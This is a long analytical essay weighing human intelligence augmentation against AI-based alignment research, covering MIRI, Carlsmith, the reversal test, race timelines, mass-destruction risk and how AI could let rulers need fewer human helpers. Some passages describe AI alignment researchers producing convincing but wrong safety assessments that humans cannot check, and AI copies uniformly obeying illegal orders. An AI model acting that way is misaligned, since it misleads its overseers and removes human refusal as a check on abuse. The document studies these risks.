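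MIRI gives Einstein as an example of someone who could get a theory right from little evidence. He worked out general relativity by thinking hard, long before anyone put clocks in orbit and saw them disagree with clocks on the ground. MIRI hopes that people a little beyond his level would catch themselves rationalising, and might reach the point where "whenever they expect to succeed, they do succeed". Most sciences don't need that reliability, because a wrong theory wastes only a few careers, but MIRI thinks the first serious error with superintelligence could kill everyone.

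History gives little support to MIRI's guess that people slightly more able than Isaac Newton or Albert Einstein would judge their own ideas reliably. Neither man did, despite his great ability. Newton wrote about a million words on alchemy, and Einstein spent most of his last thirty years on a unified field theory that never worked.

Governments could at least test that guess. They could ask augmented researchers to predict the results of a few hundred untried experiments and say how confident they were in each prediction, then run the experiments. A bad record would be a clear warning, but a good one wouldn't prove that the same people could judge a plan for superintelligence, which allows no trial run.

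An alternative to making humans smarter is to have AI do the alignment research. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, thinks this is usually the better option. A safe AI that matches the best human alignment researchers should be no harder to build than a safe superintelligence. So if unaided humans could build the superintelligence, they could also build the AI researcher, which would then finish the work much faster. He reserves "enhanced human labor", from emulations or augmented people, for the case where neither unaided humans nor AI researchers are good enough. It appeals to him because augmented humans might have human-like values by default, while an AI researcher is safe only if somebody has already had some success in giving it such values.

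Much depends on whether people can tell good research by AI from bad. Carlsmith thinks they can when the research aims to improve a measurable score, and usually can when it resembles ordinary science or mathematics. Conceptual research is harder to judge because nobody can run an experiment or check a proof, so people have to "just think about it". He finds it hard to see how ordinary online gig workers, even with AI help, could judge new work in string theory. He proposes automating the checkable research first and using it to find better ways of judging the rest.

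In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that AI systems doing alignment research could produce convincing but catastrophically wrong safety assessments, even if they weren't trying to deceive anyone. Many of the tasks have no clear standard of success, and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. Researchers also can't simply give a very advanced AI the chance to do serious harm and see whether it does, so they have to measure something else, such as honesty, and hope that it is a good proxy.

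If human judgement is the weak point in AI safety, people with better judgement would help. But ordinary people couldn't check an augmented researcher's proof any more than they could check an AI's. They would have to trust the researcher, so the argument that smarter humans would be more competent judges depends on the argument that they would share ordinary people's values.

The case for smarter humans also depends on how much time there is. Carlsmith supports cautious work on enhanced human labor, but he worries that it would require holding back AI for too long, and he thinks it unwise to rely on. Unlike emulations, people with enhanced brains would think at about human speed and couldn't be copied. Anyone who believes that thousands of tireless AI researchers at the level of the best humans would fail must also explain why fewer, slower people would succeed. The only good answer is that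 some ideas are beyond any number of ordinary experts, however long they work.

### Do good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones?

Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt) thinks that extra intelligence helps with good outcomes more than with bad ones, because good outcomes are more specific and take more knowledge to achieve. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, what to do next and how to look after the wound to make the patient better. Similarly, it is easier to make a pile of nuclear material melt down than to get useful power from it, and easier to build an AI that wreaks havoc than one that does good.

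He adds that many good results allow only one attempt. A country has one government at a time and can't try out a hundred constitutions to see which works best over a century. By contrast, people building a dangerous AI can fail as often as they like, because a failed attempt kills nobody and teaches them something. Intelligence should matter most where trial and error is impossible, because people have to think the problem through beforehand.

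This argument works well for harms that people can already cause. More intelligence helps a surgeon much more than it helps someone commit a stabbing. But some harms aren't possible yet, and if they require fewer new ideas than the matching benefits, a smarter society will probably develop the harms first. Physicists built an atomic bomb in the 1940s, years before anyone built a nuclear power station. Extra ideas are safest when people can choose which problem to work on first, as they could during the halt in AI development that MIRI wants.

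He also argues that people want AI because they hope it will cure cancer, extend life and make everything cheaper. If millions of gifted people were already doing these things, fewer people would think AI was worth the risk.

Companies have other motives, though. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) writes that they see advanced AI as a way to replace workers and capture a large part of the world's $100 trillion annual output. Governments want a military advantage. Gifted humans are a poor substitute for AI for either purpose. Beren very roughly estimates that a genetically augmented baby might cost $100,000 to produce, about the same as a top AI computing node. The node can start work the day it arrives, run all night and do what its owner asks, whereas the baby needs twenty years of food and schooling and may then choose an unrelated career.

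So abundance is unlikely to change the minds of AI companies, though it might sway voters. Benson-Tilsen notes that developers who want AI for other reasons would find it harder to justify themselves in public, and a ban would be easier to maintain if people didn't feel it was keeping them from a cure for cancer.

He also expects a richer society to be healthier and more careful, with more resources for overseeing AI research. He suspects that bullying and bad schools push some clever children towards AI, though he has no idea whether this is true of 4 per cent of them or 40. As evidence that abundance improves societies, he cites the centuries-long trend towards longer lives, less war and more freedom. But the same centuries produced nuclear weapons and the AI he worries about, so although the trend shows that richer people live better, it doesn't show that they are further from catastrophe.

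Benson-Tilsen thinks smarter AI researchers would be more likely to see the danger of their work and stop. Most people would be horrified if someone tried to draw their blood with a needle just used on a patient with HIV. They can't see the virus, but they understand it well enough for the threat to feel real. A very smart researcher might feel the same way about AI. And if many people who were plainly smarter and better informed kept saying that AI must not be built, the other researchers would find it hard to continue.

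The heads of the leading AI companies pose a problem for this argument. As Aguirre points out, the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed a statement that advanced AI poses a risk of extinction. They understood the warning well enough to sign it, but they kept building the technology. Each may believe that a rival would build it first if they stopped, and a higher IQ would not make that belief less reasonable. Benson-Tilsen concedes that very clever people can talk themselves into things, but he thinks this gets harder as the danger becomes more concrete.

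His general reply to objections of this kind is that solving the problems they raise will take more brainpower. He applies this to society turning its cleverest people towards dangerous work, which he considers a terrible problem, and to a shortage of wisdom or good values, which he sees as partly matters of understanding. He may be right that such problems need better ideas. But he treats every objection as a reason for more intelligence, so we can't use his reply to judge whether the extra intelligence would fix a problem before making it worse.

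### Why should today's level be the best one?

Benson-Tilsen's shortest argument is that making people less intelligent would not reduce existential risk, and today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, so making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk. He says this isn't really a proof.

Bostrom and Ord (2006) introduced the idea in *The Reversal Test* as a way to detect status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. In one study they describe, researchers offered the same six combinations of price and reliability to two groups of electricity customers in California, one of which had much more reliable service than the other. About six in ten customers in each group preferred the combination they already had, and fewer than 6 per cent preferred the other group's.

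The test can be pictured as a graph with average intelligence along the bottom and the quality of life in society up the side. The line may rise and fall, but only a few points on it can be peaks. Someone who thinks that both more and less intelligence would make things worse is claiming that we are at a peak now. That may be true, but it would be a remarkable coincidence, so Bostrom and Ord ask for a reason and suspect bias if the person has none.

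One possible reason is that schools, laws and customs suit people as they are now. Tax codes, for example, balance fairness against the need to be simple enough to follow. A cleverer population might outgrow its games and would need new school curricula, though schools already rewrite these for trivial reasons. Bostrom and Ord reply that society would go through this disruption only once and would enjoy the benefits for ever.

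Bostrom and Ord support the reply with a thought experiment. A poison gets into the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage, so doctors offer a safe gene therapy that raises intelligence just enough to make up for it. Surely people should accept it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and everyone is about to become cleverer than people were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would want to add more poison to prevent this. They argue that if it is good to let intelligence rise in this case, it would also have been good to raise it if there had never been any poison.

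The reversal test works well against vague unease about enhancement, but less well for existential risk, where Benson-Tilsen applies it. A one-time harm can still be too great if it is extinction, because nobody will be left to enjoy the benefits. If augmented people could design new weapons ten years before governments learned to control them, those ten years would matter more than the centuries of better government that might have followed. Bostrom and Ord answer that smarter people might also prevent pandemics and other disasters that would otherwise have killed us. They may be right, but the case then depends on how the risks enhancement creates compare with those it prevents, and the reversal test doesn't estimate either.

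The claim that less intelligence wouldn't make us safer is also open to doubt. No other species has built nuclear weapons or AI, and humans who weren't smart enough to build a computer would be safe from both, though they would also be helpless against an asteroid. Benson-Tilsen could fairly reply that we already have the weapons and computers, so making everyone less intelligent now would only put less capable people in control of them.

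Bostrom and Ord admit in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a larger change is more likely to go past an optimum. If the best average IQ were 120, a gain of ten points for everyone would be an improvement, but a gain of fifty might be a mistake. The philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) argues that opponents of change can meet the demand for a reason in a way that Bostrom and Ord overlook, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they suppose.

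MIRI's plan raises a further difficulty because it would augment only a group of researchers. This would hardly change average intelligence, but it would widen the gap between the cleverest people and everyone else. The reversal test gives a much less clear result for that gap. Many people would say that a narrower gap would make society safer, so they can object to a wider one without claiming that today's is ideal.

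### Slow to grow and impossible to copy

Benson-Tilsen says his argument depends on who gets the technology. If only a few people have it, they may escape the rules that everyone else lives by. If it is widely available, the law-abiding majority also grows stronger and can keep the rest in check.

Kaarel thinks biology would help to spread power. Augmented children would grow up in different families, schools and nations, so no company would own them. They would need the same air, food and medicines as their neighbours, giving them a reason to keep the world fit for everyone. A law that stopped people from cheating an augmented child's parents out of their house would also protect the Amish. Someone with an IQ of 100 could probably keep earning a living for a long time because extra people would remain expensive, whereas an AI that did the same job could be copied for almost nothing.

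Slow growth gives everyone else time to react. Governments can pass a law in the years before a child starts school, but not in the hours a company may take to release a new AI model. Even Beren, who thinks augmented people would be harder to align, accepts that the first generation would give humanity 10 to 20 years of warning. Biology also limits how intelligent people could become, because skulls can't grow much larger and the existing human gene pool contains only so many variants that raise intelligence.

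One commenter on Kaarel's note disputes critics' worry that humanity would split into a clever caste and an ordinary one. The commenter argues that some parents would choose only to avoid disease, while others would choose as much intelligence as they could get. Since polygenic scores explain only a small part of the differences in IQ, even determined parents would get a wide range of results. The commenter also thinks the price could fall to between $5,000 and $25,000 per embryo if governments prevented monopolies. These are guesses about a technology that doesn't exist, but they suggest that intelligence would vary continuously rather than divide people into two groups.

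The slow pace is not guaranteed, however. Beren calculates that a trillion dollars a year, roughly the scale of investment in AI data centres, would pay for 10 million augmented babies annually, more than twice the number of babies born in the United States each year. The scheme would need artificial wombs, which nobody has yet made work for humans. With them, a determined state could raise a very large generation in its own institutions rather than in separate families.

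Kaarel's argument also conflicts with MIRI's plan. Kaarel's augmented people are safe partly because they live scattered lives and depend on their neighbours. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a "crack team" of supergeniuses who would help steer the world through the arrival of superintelligence. Such a team would have to work together, probably in secret and under somebody's control. The plan can still rely on shared human motives for safety, but it gives up most of the protection that comes from living scattered lives.

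### Better tools instead of better brains

Aguirre wants to empower people without altering them. He thinks governments were right to restrict the bioengineering of humans, among other things, and would like them to restrict advanced AI in the same way. He instead proposes "Tool AI", which gives people more ability and leaves them in charge. These tools would count as augmentation in the broad sense, and many already exist.

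Aguirre distinguishes three properties of an AI system: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very intelligent. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players at the board game Go, is highly intelligent but not general. He considers systems with only one of the properties fairly safe, and would allow those with two under careful supervision. He would ban systems that combine all three at or above the level of the best humans, because that combination would let a machine replace a person entirely.

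He believes humanity would lose surprisingly little this way. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, used only about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that the language model GPT-4 did. Biologists with better tools could find many of the cures that people hope to get from advanced AI, though he admits it would take longer. If some great benefit turned out to need advanced AI, humanity could still build that AI once someone had shown how to do so safely.

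The argument from shared descent applies differently to AI tools, which need no human values of their own as long as a human user supplies the values by making the important decisions. Aguirre therefore wants guarantees that the user stays in control, with a stated probability of failure and a good reason to believe it, as engineers already provide for aircraft. Such guarantees may be hard to get. He concedes that pushing generality, capability or autonomy very far tends to increase the other two, and that it may be difficult to build a general and very capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous.

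Even if MIRI is right that a tool strong enough to solve alignment would be dangerous, people could use weaker tools to help hold off advanced AI. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, suggest AI systems that forecast the effects of new technology, help rival countries negotiate, or verify that each is keeping to a treaty without revealing its secrets. They argue that getting such tools even a few months earlier could matter, if the tools arrive before the dangers they are meant to prevent. That gives tools a large advantage over genetic methods, which are decades away.

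The drawback is that tools lack the protections Kaarel finds in people. A tool takes no time to mature and can serve a million users at once, or only one. Aguirre notes that someone who wants to make chemical weapons today has to find willing chemists, while a capable tool might offer the same skill with complete loyalty. He gives "a clear...maybe" as his answer to whether humanity could manage such tools.

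## Could smarter humans make catastrophe more likely?

Many clever people already work on making AI more powerful, and far fewer work on making it safe. If augmentation produced a generation of gifted people who chose careers in the same way, dangerous AI could arrive sooner. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (January 2026), Benson-Tilsen, who works on augmentation himself, tries to list every way it might increase the risk from AI. He says he doesn't believe many of these arguments as he states them, but that some give him "some real pause".

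He assumes that anyone who wants augmentation can have it. Augmentation would be easier to defend if only people of good character got it, but he considers that restriction impractical and ethically troubling. Some parents already use embryo screening to avoid disease, and offering the same technology to some families but not others would be hard to justify.

### Which work would speed up most?

Greater intelligence would speed up some kinds of work more than others. Ten brilliant mathematicians might find a proof years sooner, but they could do little to shorten a planning inquiry, where most of the time goes to notifying residents and hearing their objections. Benson-Tilsen's rough test is whether augmentation would speed up dangerous work more than the work that protects us.

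He loosely divides AI research into scaling and exploration. Scaling research, which he calls "Red", applies far more money and computing power to ideas that already work. Exploratory research, which he calls "Blue", looks for new ideas. He thinks scaling is more likely to set off a sudden leap in AI at any given moment, while exploration does more to bring advanced AI closer in the long run.

Exploratory research depends on difficult ideas, so smarter people would speed it up a great deal. It also suits many of them, since someone who enjoys technical puzzles can do it alone on an ordinary computer. That would make it hard for a government to detect, or even to define in a law.

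Scaling research depends more on chips and electricity than on genius, so smarter researchers would directly speed it up less. But AI companies can afford to recruit the most gifted graduates, and a child who grows up hearing warnings about AI may still take the best-paid job on offer, as many people do now. Inspectors can find a large data centre by its energy use and heat, but its owners can pay lobbyists to oppose restrictions. Benson-Tilsen also suggests that AI companies might hurry to finish before augmented people could replace or stop them. *FAQ isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help* suggests the opposite could happen, with visible progress on augmentation making people less eager to build advanced AI.

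Smarter humans would probably help regulation least. Campaigners already know how to explain the danger, but millions of people need time to hear the explanation and get used to the idea. If augmentation works only on embryos, hardly any of today's voters and politicians will have it. Disputes over augmentation could also distract governments from AI. Benson-Tilsen compares AI regulation with efforts to stop tax evasion and pirated media, where enforcement can fail once the evaders become resourceful enough.

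That is also a possible answer to the reversal test, because it suggests that a rapid rise in intelligence could weaken controls that now work tolerably well.

Benson-Tilsen gives several reasons to doubt that alignment research would gain as much from smarter researchers as exploratory AI research would, even though both depend on difficult ideas. People who want to make an AI more powerful can try a hundred changes, see which ones work and combine them. The hardest alignment problems may appear only in AI systems that don't exist yet. Progress in alignment often consists of learning that an approach can't work, which gives colleagues less to build on.

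Benson-Tilsen compares alignment research to P versus NP, a famous open problem in mathematics that asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Mathematicians have proved that certain families of methods will never settle it, and a newcomer who doesn't know those results may spend years on a hopeless method. In the same way, a thousand new alignment researchers might often duplicate one another's efforts, while a thousand new AI engineers could work on a thousand different improvements. Benson-Tilsen isn't sure that the comparison is exact.

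Alignment also requires patience, humility and a habit of looking for flaws in one's own ideas, which IQ tests measure poorly. He suspects that alignment mainly needs more extremely clever people, whereas AI research can also use people who are only fairly clever. That would be a problem if augmentation stayed weak. Embryo selection adds about six IQ points, which seems enough to produce many more competent engineers but few more people as clever as Einstein.

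If every child gained six IQ points and the spread stayed the same, the normal curve suggests there would be 2.4 times as many people with IQs above 130, about 3.5 times as many above 145 and about seven times as many above 175. The proportional increase would be largest at the highest IQs, although most of the additional people above 130 would still be below 145.

### Could alignment win the race?

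Suppose that, at today's pace, alignment needs 40 more years of work and advanced AI needs 20. If augmentation makes AI research 1.5 times faster, advanced AI will arrive in 20 ÷ 1.5, or about 13.3 years. To finish first, alignment researchers would have to do 40 years' work in less time than that:

required speed-up = (40 ÷ 20) × 1.5 = 3

So if augmentation made AI research 1.5 times faster, it would have to make alignment research more than three times faster for alignment to be solved first. An equal speed-up would not be enough, because if both went twice as fast, alignment would take 20 years and advanced AI would take ten.

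These figures flatter augmentation, because they assume that the augmented researchers start work today. If they start later, they have less time to catch up:

| When augmented researchers start | Years from then until advanced AI | Speed-up alignment must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 13.3 | 3 times |
| In 10 years | 6.7 | 4.5 times |
| In 15 years | 3.3 | 7.5 times |

The Alignment Forum's entry on *differential intellectual progress* explains why alignment might start so far behind. Building a safe superintelligence requires knowing both how to build a powerful AI and how to align it, while building an unsafe one requires only the first. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who proposed the term, recommended that work on AI safety advance faster than work on AI's abilities, which a general speed-up of science wouldn't achieve.

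Speeding up alignment and AI research equally can still do harm, even if alignment would not have been solved in time anyway, because it leaves less time for everyone else. Suppose that advanced AI would arrive in 20 years without augmentation, and that governments need 15 years to agree on a worldwide ban, with or without augmentation. Without it, they finish five years before advanced AI arrives. If augmentation makes AI research go 1.5 times faster, they finish almost two years too late.

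The example also shows why MIRI wants AI development to stop first. During a complete halt, alignment researchers aren't racing anyone, so any speed-up helps. At 1.5 times today's pace, they would finish 40 years of work in about 27 years. But a ban would have the most trouble stopping exploratory research, which people could continue on home computers and which smarter people could speed up most.

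### Would cleverer people see the danger?

Augmented people would change the race if they saw the danger of advanced AI and refused to work on it. Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, hopes they would. He compares them to someone who has played with exponential growth since the age of eight and is afraid as soon as they hear about the first thousand cases of a new disease. A thousand cases sounds like a small number to most people, but if the cases double every three days, there will be a million within about a month.

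In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Wei Dai objects that the world already has plenty of very intelligent people. He calculates that about 11 million people have IQs above 145, and says almost none of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, are trying to do anything about the risk from AI. Dai no longer finds it believable that they have never thought about the risk, though one could have said so ten years ago. He concludes that strategic competence, roughly the ability to see which problems matter most and what to do about them, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. If he is right, augmentation could create harder strategic problems without making people much better at solving them.

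The figure of 11 million is too high because it applies the average IQ of rich, healthy countries to the whole world. Dai's revised estimates are about six or seven million, which hardly affects his argument.

But AI safety work can be rare among very clever people and still be far rarer among everyone else. The same *FAQ* implies that about 3,000 people work on AI safety. Suppose a third of them have IQs above 145. Then about 1 in 6,500 people with IQs that high works on AI safety, compared with about 1 in 4 million other people. On these figures, people with IQs above 145 are about 600 times as likely as others to work on safety.

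But very clever people are also much more likely than others to become AI researchers, so this doesn't settle the matter in favour of augmentation. The outcome of the race depends on how many of them choose AI research for each one who chooses safety. Dai's figures don't show whether that ratio gets better or worse as IQ rises.

Dai also assumes that anyone with good strategic judgement would see AI as an urgent problem. But a mathematician with excellent judgement might consider the danger and think it small, or believe she is more useful in mathematics.

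Benson-Tilsen replied to Dai that he was still thinking the question through. He groups strategic competence with other rare abilities, such as solving deep philosophical problems, understanding people very different from oneself and organising large groups. He guesses that each requires intelligence and other traits that nobody has yet identified. A higher IQ could help people with those traits achieve much more, while people without them can sometimes use intelligence as a poor substitute. For example, someone with no gift for empathy can learn to understand others by being very clever and working very hard.

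If the unknown traits that make a good strategist are unrelated to IQ, and one very clever person in 10,000 has them, then having ten times as many very clever people would mean ten times as many good strategists. There would also be ten times as many clever people with poor judgement, who would still outnumber the strategists by about 10,000 to one. Benson-Tilsen therefore wants to find out how upbringing, culture and perhaps genetics could develop those traits too.

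He compares what might happen otherwise to a three-year-old suddenly gaining an adult's strength, which would be a disaster unless the child also gained an adult's self-control. Augmentation could create the same imbalance in humanity, because laboratories can select only for traits they can measure, and IQ is much easier to measure than wisdom.

The first augmented people may differ from today's clever people in other ways. If most of society disapproves of augmentation, the parents who choose it will tend to care little about disapproval, and their children may grow up the same way. Persecution could make the children feel that they owe society nothing. They might also form a close community whose members share the same mistakes about AI and fail to correct them.

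Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, considered many of these questions in 2013, in notes he described as quickly sketched. He thought that people with IQs of 130 to 170 could probably work out how to build safe AI in 50 to 150 years, if they worked on the right problems and weren't racing anyone. If they failed, he expected it to be because they lacked rationality or philosophical skill, and he wasn't confident that either keeps improving above an IQ of about 140.

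He expected a powerful augmentation technology to spread widely and speed up science and economic growth. He regretfully leaned towards the view that humanity was more likely to build safe AI if growth was slower. He also considered keeping the technology secret for the use of safety researchers, but thought this would be very hard. One exception was a treatment with, say, a 10 per cent risk of cancer, which a few people devoted to safe AI might accept but most other AI researchers would not. Some of his colleagues, including Yudkowsky, disagreed with parts of his analysis. MIRI now supports augmentation, provided that AI development stops first.

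Benson-Tilsen sometimes doubts the sincerity of people who expect augmentation to increase the risk. He argues that if society reliably turned extra ability to bad ends, they ought to spend all their time finding out why and fixing it, and most of them don't. But how they spend their time has no bearing on whether they are right, because people can recognize a danger without devoting their lives to fixing it.

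### Is it easier to destroy than to protect?

AI researchers would probably cause a catastrophe by accident. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu are more concerned about people who would cause one on purpose. They published their argument in 2008, with nuclear and biological weapons as the main examples. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes the five claims in which they sum it up:

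1. Causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good.
2. As science advances, small groups and even individuals gain the power to harm millions, and cognitive enhancement would speed up science.
3. In a population of billions, a few people are bound to want to use that power.
4. Nobody can yet improve human morals enough to prevent this, and nobody is likely to be able to soon.
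5. Scientific progress is therefore in one respect a change for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the harm until effective moral enhancement exists.

Cognitive enhancement here means roughly the same thing as intelligence augmentation. *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced* (Persson and Savulescu, 2017) describes moral enhancement as strengthening altruism and the sense of justice.

The risk of an attack with a weapon of mass destruction rises with the number of people capable of one. Suppose one person in a hundred million would use such a weapon in a given year if they had one. If a thousand people have the means, the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000 a year, but with a million people it is about 1 per cent a year, or 63 per cent over a century.

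Augmentation could greatly increase the number of people capable of designing a catastrophic weapon. If designing one takes an IQ of 145, about 1 person in 740 is clever enough. If everyone gained 15 points, about 1 in 44 would be, which is about 17 times as many. Most of them would still lack the materials and laboratory experience, so the danger would grow by less.

People can use a discovery without being as clever as the person who made it. The scientist Michael Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", meaning simple, cheap instructions that a small group with an ordinary education could follow to cause a catastrophe. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, Nielsen (2024) says nobody knows of such a recipe today, but he thinks people will probably discover one if science continues under present institutions.

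Nielsen warns against dismissing the idea because it sounds far-fetched. Admiral William Leahy, the US military's chief of staff at the end of the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry but was sure the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen accepts that intelligence augmentation might help against a rogue AI, but says it could also create new opportunities for misuse.

Harris rejects the claim that harming is easier than helping. In December 2009, a passenger named Jasper Schuringa overpowered a man who was trying to set off a bomb on an airliner carrying 290 people, and probably saved them all within minutes. Giving a child polio vaccine on a sugar lump takes no longer than firing a gun, and both vaccines and guns took a long time to develop.

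Persson and Savulescu (2011) point out in their reply, *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, that anyone with a car could drive into a crowd on any day, while few people ever get the chance to save a crowd. The World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate smallpox took ten years and had to cover every country. Someone who deliberately released the virus could start a global epidemic much faster. They compare a human life to a house of cards, which falls if anyone removes a single card.

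Harris is right that a rescue can be as quick as a killing. But Persson and Savulescu need only show that people have more opportunities to kill than to rescue, and that is surely true.

Harris's better objection is that many disasters involve no malice. He cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that a global village will have its global village idiots. A kinder person could still cause a disaster by mistake, and better morals would not stop an asteroid or a natural epidemic. Greater intelligence might help with all of these. Harris adds that people die every day from diseases that faster science might have cured, so more people would die if we waited for moral enhancement.

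Persson and Savulescu answer that they never proposed putting cognitive enhancement on hold. They called progress worse in one respect, not worse overall, and they want some of the faster scientific progress used to find ways to improve people's morals. But they also suggest that technological progress became harmful overall about half a century ago, when people gained the power to make life on Earth impossible. They think it will remain so until people can handle that power responsibly.

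Harris also quotes Elizabeth Fenton's *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010), a response to the 2008 paper. Fenton found it difficult not to read the paper's pessimism as a call to slow science down until people understand moral enhancement better. Gordon and Ragonese argue in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that such a delay would also hold up moral enhancement. According to the review *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, Adam Carter and Emma Gordon doubt that anyone can cleanly separate cognitive from moral enhancement.

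### Why does the same premise lead to opposite conclusions?

Benson-Tilsen starts from nearly the same premise as the philosophers Persson and Savulescu, that it is easier to hurt than to help. He infers that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones, so extra intelligence should favour good outcomes. Persson and Savulescu infer that extra intelligence will let more people cause terrible harm. Both inferences could be right, but at different stages of knowledge.

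Suppose that people can build a certain weapon once they have 10 units of knowledge, but can't defend against it until they have 15. Below 10 units, each new idea brings the weapon closer, as Persson and Savulescu fear. Between 10 and 15, each new idea brings the defence closer, as Benson-Tilsen hopes. If knowledge grows by one unit a year, people are exposed to the weapon for five years. If augmentation doubles that rate, they are exposed for two and a half.

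For small risks, the total danger is roughly:

total risk = risk in each year × years of exposure

Halving the dangerous period halves the total risk only if the yearly risk stays the same. If augmentation also makes 17 times as many people able to build the weapon, and each is as likely as before to use it, the total risk rises more than eightfold. Which of the two conclusions is right therefore depends on whether augmentation shortens the dangerous period by a larger factor than it raises the yearly risk.

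Whether smarter humans would make catastrophe more likely probably depends on the weapon. If defending against it takes only a good idea and a factory, smarter people could provide the defence much sooner. A defence that needs every country to cooperate, as smallpox eradication did, might not come much sooner, for the same reasons that Benson-Tilsen expects regulation to be slow. Nielsen adds that the order of discoveries matters, since a missile is less dangerous if an effective shield already exists. Some weapons may be so hard to defend against that the only protection is to never do the research that leads to them, and speeding up science in general would make those weapons more likely.

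The main danger from advanced AI comes from people who don't want to hurt anyone. That strengthens the case for augmentation, because greater intelligence may help a researcher recognise a mistake but wouldn't stop a murderer from wanting to kill. However, the researcher has to recognise the mistake before the AI is finished, and in the race example, faster AI research cuts the time available from 20 years to about 13.

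## How would cognitive tools magnify the harm a bad ruler can do?

Rulers command the police that a lone attacker has to hide from, and they have killed far more people than lone attackers have. They could do it only because thousands of others drove the trains, guarded the camps and kept the records. If machines could do that work, a ruler would need fewer helpers.

The argument that cognitive tools magnify the harm done by bad rulers has five steps:

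1. Some rulers have aims that harm other people.
2. At present, ignorance, error, dependence on other people and death limit the harm they do.
3. Cognitive tools loosen some of these limits.
4. Nothing else tightens by as much at the same time.
5. So a ruler with the same character does more harm and is harder to remove.

Steps 1 to 4 are empirical claims, and the conclusion follows only if all of them hold. There is plenty of historical evidence that rulers can have harmful aims and that they face limits in pursuing them. Claims about what cognitive tools will do rest partly on measurement and partly on forecasts. The claim that no other limit tightens is easy to overlook, and it is the least certain, because a ruler's opponents can use tools too. The argument doesn't depend on power corrupting people or attracting bad ones, since the comparison is between the same ruler with and without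 the tools.

### What limits a ruler now?

Frightened people don't tell a ruler what they think of him. On 21 December 1989, the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu addressed a mass rally in Bucharest, apparently expecting applause. The crowd booed. He fled by helicopter the next day, and soldiers shot him on Christmas Day. An AI system that read everyone's messages might have warned him to cancel the rally.

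Rulers also make bad plans. Adolf Hitler invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 expecting to win within months, and the war he started there destroyed his regime. A good strategic adviser might have talked him out of invading if he had been willing to listen.

Even a well-informed ruler with a good plan needs people to carry it out. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 91,000 people full-time, or one for every 180 inhabitants, and used well over 100,000 informers. People had to steam open letters and listen to telephone calls, and any of them might be lazy, sympathetic or indiscreet. Software can now transcribe calls and pick out the suspicious ones, so a modern Stasi could manage with far fewer staff.

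Finally, rulers die, and better advice and surveillance wouldn't prevent that. Joseph Stalin died in March 1953, and within a month his successors had announced an amnesty that freed about a million prisoners.

### Why do rulers need other people?

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists set out an influential answer, selectorate theory, in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with some say in who rules. The winning coalition is the smaller group within it whose support the ruler needs. This coalition may be millions of voters in a democracy or a few dozen generals in a military dictatorship. A ruler stays in power by giving the coalition more than a rival could credibly promise it.

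A ruler with £1 billion a year to spend on keeping supporters happy could give a thousand of them £1 million each, which would buy a lot of loyalty. If he had ten million supporters, he could give them only £100 each, so he would do better to spend the money on hospitals and honest courts, which benefit everyone at once. The theory therefore predicts better government where the coalition is large. If a cognitive tool lets a ruler manage with a smaller coalition, he has less reason to govern well, even if his character stays the same.

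He also has fewer people who might refuse. Suppose that 200 officers must cooperate in an illegal order, and that each refuses with a probability of 2 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that they all comply is:

0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02

The order succeeds about 2 per cent of the time. If AI systems take over the work of 180 officers, only 20 people still have to agree:

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

Now it succeeds about 67 per cent of the time, although the remaining officers are just as decent as before.

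In practice, one officer's refusal affects whether others refuse, because officers talk and watch what the others do. In August 1991, Communist hardliners seized power in Moscow and planned to storm the Russian parliament. Officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused, other commanders hesitated, and the coup collapsed after three days.

This changes the result a great deal. Suppose that nine times out of ten the officers are too frightened to resist, and each refuses with a probability of only 0.1 per cent. The tenth time, the army is rebellious and each refuses with a probability of 19.1 per cent. The average is still 2 per cent, but all 200 officers now comply about 74 per cent of the time, and all the officers in a group of 20 comply about 88 per cent of the time. The ruler gains much less from replacing 180 officers, because his main risk is a general mutiny, and 20 rebellious officers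 can stop him almost as surely as 200.

Copies of an AI model are likely to behave even more alike than frightened officers. If one copy obeys an order, the other 179 will probably obey it too, so the ruler has to overcome one set of built-in rules instead of the consciences of 180 people.

A ruler also needs ordinary workers, who pay taxes and make weapons. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argued in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that this need explains much of modern freedom. Countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built stronger economies and armies, so other governments had to do the same or fall behind. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. If AI could do all the work and the fighting, governments would lose that reason to treat people well. They would also lose a reason to let people travel freely, which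 is that people with jobs can't keep asking the state for permission.

Wiblin objected that people who owned the machines would still collect the profits. Duvenaud replied that English aristocrats owned the land before the Industrial Revolution and had all the political connections, yet they largely missed out on the new wealth. He admitted that this was one of the vaguer parts of his story. He also mentioned kings who once held absolute power and ended up as figureheads. A dictator who doesn't understand his machine economy might become a figurehead too.

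Wiblin also pointed out that people without jobs would have more time to make trouble. Duvenaud thinks this is why governments would crack down. A country can tolerate protesters blocking roads when most people have to be at work, but not when 30 or 40 per cent of the population can join in every day.

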